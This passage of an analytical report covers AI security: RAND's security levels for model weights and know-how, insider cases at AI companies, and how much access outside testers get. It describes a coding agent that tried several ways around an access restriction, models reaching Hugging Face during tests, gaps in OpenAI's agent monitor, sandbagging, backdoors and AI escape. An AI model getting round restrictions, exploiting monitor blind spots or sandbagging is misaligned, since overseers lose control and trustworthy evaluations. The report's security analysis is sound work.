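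Under SL4, third parties may never have access to the weights or the protected equipment. Read strictly, this would rule out the escorted visit by the supplier's technician in the example of the failed storage drive, so the company would need its own repair staff or would have to remove the faulty unit without its disks. People with direct access to the weights would go through a programme modelled on the one for US nuclear weapons personnel. RAND also expects a security team of about 100 people, which would be hard for a small AI company to afford.

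RAND's SL5 goes further, with a completely isolated network for training and much of the research, and tamper-proof devices for running the model commercially. No such device existed in 2024. Nobody may work on the system alone, and armed guards protect it at all times. Staff inspect every machine on the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. Such inspections might have found the Moscow typewriters much earlier, if the inspectors knew what an unaltered machine looked like. The company must write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, and vet any hardware it doesn't make itself.

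Several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month. Over a year, that limit still allows out more than half the size of a one-terabyte model's weights. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether the reviewers can tell what is in a file, which is hard with crash records and other debugging data.

The rule most relevant to maintenance covers emergencies. At SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to debug a critical fault, even if the whole service is down. This would defeat an attacker who caused the fault to get equipment connected. The company therefore needs spare parts, diagnostic tools and skilled people inside before anything breaks, and must accept a long outage if they aren't enough. RAND does not explain how a company would deal with a fault its own staff can't fix.

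RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. Later drafts have tried to define this level in more detail.

### From a persuasive AI to a copied file

Babcock and colleagues imagined an AI that would deceive its operators or break out through a software flaw. In RAND's report, the weights are a file that a thief, a spy or an employee might steal. RAND had much better evidence for its concern, including decades of real break-ins and at least one leading AI model whose weights had leaked irreversibly. Its problem was also more immediate, since companies already held weights that other people wanted.

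Babcock and colleagues define containment as barriers against the AI's own actions. Such barriers do little to keep outsiders from getting in. Even if an operator resists every argument the AI makes, a colleague can still walk out with the weights on a drive. The confinement papers also focus more on whether developers could keep an AI isolated than on whether a company with paying customers would want to.

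The RAND report leaves out much of what a model might do on its own. It explicitly excludes misuse of permitted interfaces and protection of a model against tampering, except where these could help someone steal the weights. It covers models that run harmful code, but only when someone else's carefully written prompts cause them to. Most of its strictest measures protect the weights, so a company could in principle reach SL5 and still run an agent in a poorly restricted sandbox.

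Some measures help prevent both the theft of a model's weights and the model's escape. RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and the reasoning for these layers is the same as for the dissimilar barriers that Babcock and colleagues proposed. Automatic tests of a network's isolation can find an opening before a thief or a model uses it.

### How much weight the levels can bear

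RAND based its ratings and security levels largely on expert judgement. It lists 32 interviews when describing its methods but mentions 31 experts in its conclusion. Fourteen of the 32 interviews were with people at leading AI companies, who knew how such companies operate but whose employers would have to pay for any measures RAND recommended. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND combined their views into rough scores instead of calculating averages. In its main text, RAND counts eight attacks as likely to be feasible only for states, but in its summary it gives the number as "about a dozen".

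Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and about the danger from insiders. They also agreed on the value of confidential computing, which protects data inside a processor during computation, although the technology was not ready for this use in 2024. They disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some considered output limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

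RAND described its security levels as preliminary benchmarks rather than a complete standard, and expected to correct them over time. It did not test whether companies that follow them suffer fewer thefts. This would be difficult to test because states conceal their most advanced operations and many victims never discover the theft. RAND thought its ratings might underestimate the threat for the same reason.

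The experts also disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some insisted that a company could not protect the weights without sharply cutting that number, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposed giving fewer people direct access and having more people use restricted interfaces. This is sensible, but it depends on building tools that engineers will use.

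## Staff and suppliers who can reach model weights, 2023 to 2026

A company has to know who has direct access to its model weights before it can reduce the number of people who do. AI companies publish little about this, so outsiders must infer most of it from what each job requires.

The insider cases that have come to light at AI companies since 2023 mainly concern secrets other than model weights, such as chip designs, internal documents and executives' conversations. None of the employees in the cases below is accused of copying weights. The best-known leak of weights happened outside the developer, in March 2023, when somebody posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with selected researchers. The lack of known thefts by staff is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief would not publish the weights and the theft might go unnoticed. The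 CIA learned that it had lost its hacking tools only because WikiLeaks announced it.

### Access by role

Access to an AI company's systems could let harmful code in, let data or weights out, or let a model act on outside systems. In the table, "elsewhere" marks a case from outside the AI companies. A risk is "inferred" if it is based on such a case or on what the job involves.

| Role | Access the job needs | Possible outcomes | Public case | Documented or inferred |
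|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Running, changing and inspecting models | Data or weights out; model acts outside | OpenAI dismissed three in 2026 over their handling of information; they dispute its explanation | Inferred for weights |
| Product engineers | Company code, documents and offices | Data out | OpenAI engineer charged over a hidden recorder in 2026 | Alleged, for conversations |
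| Infrastructure and on-call engineers | Moving weights, changing permissions, reading logs and crash records | All three | Google engineer who took trade secrets | Documented for trade secrets, inferred for weights |
| Data-centre technicians | Handling servers, drives and cables | Code in; data or weights out | Elsewhere: false janitors who bugged a bank's computers | Inferred |
| Hardware suppliers | Delivering parts, updating firmware, examining failed parts | Code in; data or weights out | Elsewhere: the Moscow typewriters | Inferred |
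| Cloud suppliers | Running the machines that hold the weights | Code in; data or weights out | Elsewhere: the stolen Microsoft signing key | Inferred |
| Contractors | Depends on the job | All three | Elsewhere: Snowden; the companies that Stuxnet infected first | Inferred |
| Internal red-teamers and testers | Models with reduced safeguards, attack tools | Data out; model acts outside | OpenAI's July 2026 tests, in which models reached Hugging Face | Documented for models acting outside |
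| AI coding agents | Many of the permissions of the employee they work for | All three | OpenAI agent that tried to get round a restriction | Documented for the attempt, inferred for weights |

Researchers vary the most in the access they need. Those who study a model's internals may have to read all its weights, while those who test its answers can use an interface that never releases the weights. A company that gives both groups the same permissions for convenience repeats the mistake the CIA made with its development network.

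Infrastructure engineers are the closest equivalent to Snowden because large transfers of weights are part of their normal work, as large transfers of documents were part of his. They maintain the software that copies weights from storage to the many servers that run the model for customers. On-call engineers, who take turns responding to faults at any hour, need broad permissions when everyone is in a hurry. They also need debugging data, which can include some of the weights, because a server running a model holds them in memory and a full crash record copies that memory.

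Data-centre technicians need physical access to the machines but can mostly work without logging in to them. If the company encrypts its drives and keeps the keys elsewhere, a stolen drive is of little use. The main remaining danger is that a technician, knowingly or not, fits a tampered part or connects an infected device.

Suppliers provide the parts and software used in maintenance. For the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how feasible various attacks were. The experts thought amateurs and lone professionals would find it substantially harder to tamper with hardware than to get harmful code into the open-source software that most AI development depends on. So for attackers without state backing, the diagnostic program on a technician's laptop is probably a better target than a replacement part.

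Many AI companies rent computers from cloud suppliers, whose administrators and technicians they neither hire nor vet. They can encrypt stored weights so that the supplier can't read them, but a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The two highest security levels in RAND's 2024 scheme allow no third party to have access to the weights, which would be hard to meet on an ordinary rented server.

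Contractors can fill almost any of these jobs. The risk they pose depends on which permissions they receive and whether anyone removes those permissions when the contract ends.

Internal red-teamers attack their own company's models and systems to find weaknesses. Like some outside evaluators, they may work with models that have fewer safeguards. Any misconduct would be hard to spot because setting off alarms is part of their job. This kind of work can also do harm that no staff member intended, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

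### Cases at Google and OpenAI

In 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. The files could help a rival build the machines that train and run models, but they were not model weights. Google found out in late 2023, and the Justice Department charged him with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* cites the case as an example of espionage against US technology firms. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

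OpenAI began restricting its staff's access in the summer of 2024 and tightened the rules in 2025. According to McKay, who summarises a *Financial Times* report, the company practised "information tenting", which limited who could see sensitive work and where they could talk about it. While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office areas. OpenAI also put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, and blocked connections to outside networks unless someone had explicitly approved them.

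McKay does not specify what was on the offline computers, which may have held the weights of unreleased models. Offline storage can protect a model's master copy, but a company that sells access to the model also needs working copies on servers that customers' requests can reach, and those copies need other defences.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's, which hastened these restrictions. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model to imitate another model's answers. The restrictions could not have prevented this, because anyone with enough access to the public product can attempt distillation without an insider or a copy of the weights.

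Also in 2025, OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which was responsible for keeping weights and other software secrets from outsiders. Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relays a report by The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and said it was adapting the team to a wider range of threats as the company grew. Zafar mentions no theft.

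### The recorder in the conference room

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. It was hidden in toilet paper behind the television and connected to one of the set's USB ports. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the recorder had been there for about two days and its contents were encrypted.

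Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as a product team engineer. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations in an executive meeting room. He was not authorized to take part in meetings there, but security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates. OpenAI reported the hidden device to the FBI and dismissed him, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*.

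These are allegations, and the case has not gone to trial. In late November a judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. He was to pay half, and three friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Prosecutors then sought to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. They were due to make the request in court on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

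Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. A microphone can pick up a technical idea explained in a few sentences, though it can't copy model weights. The alleged method resembles the one Soviet intelligence used with the Moscow typewriters.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers think the case shows a need for tighter limits on what employees can access. Such limits on documents and code would not have kept a recorder out of a conference room. Keeping recorders out requires locked rooms and regular searches for unknown devices, which RAND recommended in 2024.

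### Former employees' warnings and new security staff

Several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with the company's practices. They said staff had warned senior leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

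The five people complained mainly about how much employees could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, and anyone who could read the code could also see technical details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting site GitHub and the messaging service Slack. OpenAI and one of the five said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

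OpenAI also said that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository did not contain the weights. The former employees' complaints don't contradict this, since they concern code and research notes. The five people are anonymous and partly describe past practice, so their accounts are better evidence of a long-running dispute than of how well OpenAI protects its secrets today. In August 2026, before anyone found the recorder, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one source.

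OpenAI and its competitors have also hired former counterintelligence staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing a *Financial Times* article, reports that in August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its own staff. Meta's superintelligence laboratory has its own building, which even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter.

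Anthropic said in a filing before its stock market listing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that governments and competitors might pressure its employees. Former intelligence officers know how to investigate both problems. But the NSA and the CIA had plenty of people with those skills when they lost huge amounts of secret material, so hiring former officers is weak evidence that a company's weights are safe.

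### Coding agents with staff permissions

An AI coding agent writes and tests software on an employee's instructions. It reads the company's code, runs commands and changes files, often with many of the employee's permissions. OpenAI's internal agents had access that would make a person an insider. They could reach some company systems, read the code and documentation behind the company's safeguards and in some cases try to alter them, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026).

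Some controls designed for people don't work on agents. An agent has no background to check, and if it uses an employee's login, its actions are logged as the employee's. The two-person rule gives little protection if an engineer can have one agent approve what another has written. Companies can avoid the last two problems by giving each agent its own credentials with limited permissions and requiring a second human to approve sensitive actions. Agents are also easier to monitor than human insiders, because a company can record every command they issue and whatever reasoning they write down.

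OpenAI uses another model to read these records. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, this monitor rates how serious any problem is and sends suspicious cases to staff. In its first five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by red-teamers testing it. No real session reached the highest level, which is for serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately.

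In one case Tarre describes, an agent was denied access and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to an approach that complied. OpenAI decided that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this and reworded them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. OpenAI found no evidence that its agents had motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation, but an agent can still cross a boundary just by trying too hard to finish a job.

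OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in ordinary use. The monitor caught everything in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but the company said the test was easier in several respects than monitoring real work. Less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local setups, but out of tens of millions of sessions, that could still be tens of thousands.

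Reviewing a session after it ends also works better for protecting weights than for preventing other harms. At one megabyte a second, 5.4 gigabytes would leave during an hour-long session and the half-hour wait that follows, or about 0.3% of a two-terabyte file. But in the same time an agent could send out a password or attack an outside system. Faster reviews might eventually let OpenAI check actions before they happen.

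AI tools also make human insiders more capable. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, Alfozan used an AI tool available to OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. The complexity of OpenAI's shared code repository may once have deterred some attackers, but an agent can now search it quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access to a company's code may show people information they have no permission to see. An assistant should therefore be able to search only what its user is allowed to read.

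### Why know-how is harder to isolate

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems "algorithmic insights". These include model designs, ways of preparing training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it more efficiently. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

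Unlike a weights file, know-how is spread across code, documents, messages, slides and people's memories, and many employees need some of it to do their jobs. It can also be very compact. Experts told RAND that even the idea behind the transformer, the design most modern language models are based on, could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party. The output limits RAND proposed for weights would not stop someone from sending out a few paragraphs of text.

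Stolen weights give a thief one working model. A thief who steals a better training method can use it for several generations of models, but only with enough chips, data and skilled engineers. A small criminal group would therefore probably get more out of weights, while a rival company or a state might prefer the method.

The report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as RAND's 2024 report on weights, which had 38. Six are new:

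- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out of current staff in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the premises
- watching or listening from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later helps to leak secrets

RAND says it took the other 38 from the earlier report, but it must have regrouped or replaced some, because the numbers in several categories have changed. For example, the category for reaching data or networks has grown from three vectors to nine, and only two of the nine are new. Even so, the emphasis has clearly changed. Surveillance was usually just one step towards stealing weights, but it may be all a thief needs to steal an idea. RAND published the report on July 20, 2026, about ten weeks before OpenAI found the recorder.

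Experts judged that even amateurs could carry out several attacks, including the use of exposed passwords, badly configured systems and information from former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes.

RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each adds to the one before:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
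|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private AI systems for internal tests; threat detection on important computers |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments; no personal devices or removable media for AI research; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
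| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Air-gapped networks; two-person access; no AI coding assistants that run elsewhere; travel rules |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-style clearances; no remote work; living quarters on site; nobody in more than one top compartment |

A compartment is a set of secrets open only to named people. Compartments limit what one insider can take, and RAND treats them as the central defence for know-how. They would also have addressed the complaint about OpenAI's shared repository.

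Some of the strictest measures affect maintenance. At ISL4, companies must replace hardware at fixed, short intervals, which gives hidden devices less time to operate but requires more deliveries and more work by technicians. At ISL5, the rules allow no exceptions even when systems are down, so repairs must wait until someone with the right clearance can do them.

As in the 2024 report, the levels are largely based on expert opinion. Twenty experts met or sent in their views around May 2025, so their ratings may understate what AI agents can now find in a company's files. Most worked in security, and RAND lists only one under AI research and one under AI safety, so the panel was better qualified to judge the attacks than to judge how much its remedies would burden researchers.

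### The costs of internal secrecy

Critics argue that compartments slow research because people can't build on work they don't know about. OpenAI's rules during the development of o1 caused this kind of frustration. One person told the *Financial Times*, as quoted by McKay, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the approach, which suggests that the complaint had some merit. But the company finished o1 under those rules, and one anonymous comment is weak evidence of how much they slowed the work.

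This objection is stronger at the higher levels. RAND expects ISL1 and ISL2 to be a minimal burden, ISL3 to be noticeable, and ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a company operates. Researchers often have to combine ideas from several fields, so the ISL5 rule against working in two top compartments could greatly hinder their work. Experts on both sides largely agreed that the highest levels were expensive and that strong protection required them, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified the expense.

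Competition makes companies reluctant to adopt even moderately burdensome security measures. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This pressure explains why companies may choose weak protection, but it doesn't show that the choice is good, since a company that loses a training method to a competitor loses some of the lead it was moving quickly to keep.

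Secrecy might also keep staff from raising safety concerns. People can't object to a test they don't know about, and an employee who collects evidence of a problem may look like a thief to the insider-risk team. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) links the allegation to work with an outside evaluation organisation, and notes that all three had posted regularly about AI safety.

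OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety and penalising them for prioritising safety, according to Pandey's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers Over 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what information the three shared and with whom. Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues may now be more hesitant to talk to outside evaluators.

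OpenAI executives, like Teixeira's supervisors, had a warning and did not act on it properly, though secrecy doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their tests in 2026, two employees emailed senior executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* article, reports that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

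RAND's levels partly address the problem by requiring whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards. But ISL4 adds surveillance of staff and reviews of their publications and social media, which could easily discourage potential whistleblowers. A reporting channel would work better if the person receiving complaints were cleared for every compartment and did not answer to the managers responsible for the release date. Companies could also state in advance what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

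These objections apply much less to protecting weights. Encrypting drives, limiting what can leave a server and requiring several approvals for a full copy do not stop an engineer from telling colleagues that a test is badly monitored. Companies can therefore guard their weights strictly while being more selective about which ideas they keep secret. RAND also allows for this. In one of its examples, a company protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2.

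## Access given to outside testers, 2022 to 2026

Outside testers, such as red-teamers and evaluators, examine a model without working for the company that built it. Their findings are more credible than a developer's tests of its own product, but they can examine only what the developer lets them see. When deciding how much access to give, the developer has to weigh what testers might miss with limited access against the risk that they leak, lose or misuse what they are given.

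### What each form of access reveals and exposes

The simplest form of access is the public interface. Testers see the same product as customers and can find out which harmful answers get past the safeguards. Almost nothing can leak that a customer couldn't also obtain. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards distort the results and that limits on the number of requests may leave testers with too few answers for sound statistics. Tests of the released product also come too late to affect the decision to release it.

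Developers can instead open a private interface to an unreleased version with fewer safeguards. Before GPT-5 came out, outside specialists in computer security and biological risk tested it with and without safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Such tests measure full capability, but a dishonest tester, or a thief with a tester's login, could ask the version with fewer safeguards for help with a real attack.

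Several organisations that tested GPT-5 could also read its written reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers. This reasoning can show whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it, and can expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test. Competitors would value the same text for training their own models, a practice called distillation.

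A fairly shallow form of access to a model's internal workings gives the tester log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts on average. A tester who sees only answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of that exact wording by combining the figures for each token. Other wordings of the same answer need their own calculations, so some sampling is still necessary. Log-probabilities can also reveal design secrets, such as the model's size.

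Deeper access covers activations, which are the intermediate values a model calculates as it processes text, and gradients, which measure how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the result. Testers can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing at them. If the developer also lets them fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on their own examples, they can check whether suppressed harmful skills come back. A tester with all this access might reconstruct some of the weights, and the tester's notes on how to undo the safeguards would also help an attacker.

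A tester who holds the weights can do all of this without the developer's help and for as long as they like. The developer loses control of that copy, which is only as safe as the tester's computers and staff. LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta shared them in this way.

Testers also benefit from documents, such as descriptions of the training data, results of internal tests, and the thresholds at which safety filters act. These help them choose useful tests, but a leak could give competitors trade secrets or help attackers avoid the filters. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

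### The dispute over depth

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers need to see inside a model. With "black-box" access, a tester can only enter questions and read the answers. This can reveal a fault, but no finite number of questions can show that a model has none. For example, a model might have a backdoor that changes its behaviour when a certain phrase appears, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to type it. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying problem.

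One of their examples concerns a model that panders to its users' politics. A tester who can only query the model can compare its answers to people who call themselves conservative or liberal. Access to activations lets the tester also check whether the activations reflect that difference. If a classifier can't use the activations to tell the two groups apart, that is stronger evidence than similar answers would be that the model will treat them alike.

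Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for interpreting activations were imperfect, so some of the benefit of internal access had not yet been realized. They also noted that researchers had developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an openly available model. This supports their claim that internal access produces better attacks, but it also means that testers can get part of the benefit without seeing inside the model they are testing. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers and had an interest in better access.

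*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more modestly that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and avoids some of the risks of stronger forms of access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough.

The main argument for restricting outside access is that it protects the model weights. In October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to anyone except its partner Microsoft. VentureBeat quoted the company as saying that outside parties used an interface "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled". In the same article, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, said he probably spent almost half his time protecting the file that held Claude's weights.

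This is a strong argument against handing over weights but a weak one against most other kinds of access. A developer can run a version without refusals behind an interface, as it does with the public version. Many tests that use gradients or fine-tuning can also run this way, although the developer has to check what comes out. Casper and colleagues note that a small sample of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous, but that some calculations combining weights with activations could let a tester work out the rest of the weights. They also argue that employees may be a greater risk to a company's know-how than auditors are, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

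Deeper access also requires staff to set up the protections and supervise the work, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues warn that the people with the right experience may be busy. An interface also does little to control what a model does during a test. An agent's commands may run in a sandbox that the tester built, and errors in evaluators' own test environments led to incidents in 2026.

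### Grades of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that companies, evaluators and governments can describe an arrangement in the same terms:

| Level | View of the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: inputs and outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal workings | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
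| AL3 | White-box: full internal workings | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

The grades are based on how far the tester can see inside the model, which is a poor guide to how much harm misuse could do. The black-box category, AL1, includes the model's full written reasoning and versions of the model that don't refuse requests. A version that never refuses is more useful to someone planning an attack than log-probabilities are, so even AL1 access can require strict security.

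Short deadlines limit what testers can do with any of these grades of access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, testers can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. A company that grants deep access for a few days therefore takes on much of the security risk but learns little extra.

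### What the EU Code requires

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to begin enforcing those obligations on August 2, 2026, with powers that include demanding access to models and recalling them.

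The Code's rules on outside testing are in its chapter for the most advanced models, which its drafters assumed would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the Code must test such a model internally and also have independent external evaluators test it. External testing is not required if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also not required if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

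Under the Code, evaluators must receive adequate access, information, time and computing power. Access can include activations, gradients, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate", which leaves the developer a lot of discretion. The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret their three levels as matching the Code's three standards of appropriate access, which are best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. They expect these standards to change.

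In return, evaluators need their own security procedures and must agree to protect confidential information. The security rules also call for background checks on employees and contractors who might access unreleased model weights, limits on how fast interfaces release data, and sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself elsewhere.

Developers may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of an external test without the evaluator's express permission. This stops them from learning the questions and training the next model on them, but it also makes it harder for them to notice when a model under test is trying to reach an outside system. The evaluator therefore has to do the monitoring unless it agrees to let the developer watch. As a compromise, the two could agree before the test to use an automatic monitor that raises alarms about outside connections and stores nothing else.

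OpenAI has worked with government testing institutes in the United States and Britain under voluntary agreements, as it explained in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

### Testing without releasing the weights

Since 2022, researchers have proposed various forms of structured access, in which testers study a model through a controlled interface while its weights stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI has used simple forms since the launch of GPT-4, giving outside evaluators early versions of its models, some internal test results and, where necessary, a promise not to keep their data.

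These arrangements have produced published reports, including one on GPT-5 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one on o1 by Apollo Research. But testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Its sample contract treats results from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says that this review protects secrets and corrects errors, and that payment never depends on the result. Readers still can't tell from a published report what the company removed. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict the company's own.

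Another proposal is for the developer to run the tester's code on the real model. The developer first provides a mock model and mock data, which the tester uses to write and debug the test. This lets the tester use methods that need full access without receiving the weights. However, it raises Lampson's confinement problem again, because the tester's program could hide pieces of the weights in its results. Casper and colleagues described designing interfaces that are both flexible and secure as an open research problem.

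A secure enclave could protect both a developer's weights and an evaluator's test questions. It is a part of a computer's hardware that hides data from the rest of the machine and from its administrators, and it can prove which program it is running. The developer and evaluator could each put their data inside, and only the agreed results would come out. Charnock and colleagues consider such tools promising but think they probably need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. The existing enclave arrangement they cite requires all parties to be online at the same time.

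OpenAI has also asked outsiders to check its methods instead of testing the model themselves. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside organisations have the equipment and skills to repeat this work, so reviewers spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. The review improved the test without giving reviewers the means to repeat it, but they had to trust the records OpenAI showed them.

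### The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

Even a company that controls its interfaces well needs its employees to talk to evaluators. The public dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang is partly about what employees may tell evaluators. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

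OpenAI confirmed on October 1, 2026, that it had dismissed the three researchers (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* had reported an allegation that they shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI said it had acted after "a thorough investigation" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

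OpenAI has not published the details. It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak, however, wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

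Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied jointly in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they do not believe they dealt with outside parties beyond what their jobs required. They call the investigation unprecedented and say OpenAI was still developing its policies while the work went on. Balesni had been discussing with other companies how to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

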